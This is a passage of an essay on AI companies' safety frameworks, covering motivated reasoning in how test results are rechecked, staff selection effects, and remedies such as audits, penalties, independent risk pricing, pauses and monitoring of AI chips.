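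Motivated reasoning can affect which test results people choose to double-check, even if they don't ignore any. Collman and colleagues complain that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a test that wrongly flagged a model as dangerous, but gave it no way to notice a dangerous model that had passed.

Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Staff retest every flagged model and believe the result only if it is flagged again. If the two results are independent, retesting cuts the share of safe models wrongly held back from 10% to 1%, but raises the share of dangerous models missed from 20% to 36%. Everyone involved could be honest and even feel they had been especially thorough.

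A company's staff can also lean towards optimism without any of them reasoning badly. People who think alignment is nearly impossible are less likely to join a company that builds powerful AI, and some of the most worried employees leave, so agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that they are right. Pessimists have a similar problem, since a person who has argued for years that AI will probably kill everyone has reasons to find each new plan hopeless. Asking who benefits from a belief won't settle which side is right, but an experiment like Mowshowitz's test with non-programmers might help.

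A company whose leaders have talked themselves into optimism still has a plan in Bratman's sense, because they intend to carry it out. Accusing them of bad faith would be unfair, though their defence gets weaker if they avoid finding out whether they are right. For example, managers might refuse testers an extra week to resolve an ambiguous result because they don't want a definite answer before the launch. They would still not know that the model was dangerous, but they could no longer claim to have cared whether it was.

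### Different remedies

Verification and penalties are remedies for insincerity. If outsiders can check whether a company ran its tests, and a court can punish it for falsely claiming that it did, an insincere company has a reason to comply. Neither remedy improves the tests. An auditor could truthfully confirm that OpenAI had run every planned test on its long-task model before staff used it, and the model would still have failed in ways the tests didn't cover. The auditor's approval might even make people trust the model more than they should.

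If safety plans are inadequate, the remedy is better science or a halt, depending on whether the science is likely to arrive in time. Koessler and colleagues are cautiously open to better science, and suggest that risk estimates should arguably play a more direct role in decisions if they become more reliable. Soares wants an indefinite pause on progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He leaves technical alignment research off his list of priorities for governments because he doubts that companies or regulators could tell whether it was working. He would rather governments invested in alternatives such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer).

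The natural remedy for motivated reasoning is to give the judgement to somebody with less at stake. Soares proposes that panels of independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company creates. In principle, he says, companies would pay a premium for that risk to the people they endanger. If a panel put a company's chance of causing $1 trillion in damage at 1% a year, the annual premium would be $10 billion. If the company thought the true chance was 0.1%, it could save $9 billion a year by proving it, but optimism alone wouldn't lower the premium. Collman and colleagues want auditors or regulators with the skill to recognise an inadequate plan and the power to stop the work until the company fixes it.

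Sometimes the problem is instead what a company's leaders are willing to do. A commenter on Google DeepMind's summary who liked the paper thought that safety at the company depended less on better plans from its safety team than on leaders agreeing to "moderately costly things", and said the same of Anthropic. If that is right, neither more research nor auditing a framework that omits those measures will fix the problem. The leaders would have to agree to the measures, or a regulator would have to require them.

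A halt would also need verification. If companies promised to stop at a certain level of capability, each would have a strong reason to carry on in secret, so even a critic who thinks every current plan is hopeless would need some way to check that they had stopped. Soares asks governments to monitor AI chips as well as to halt their improvement.
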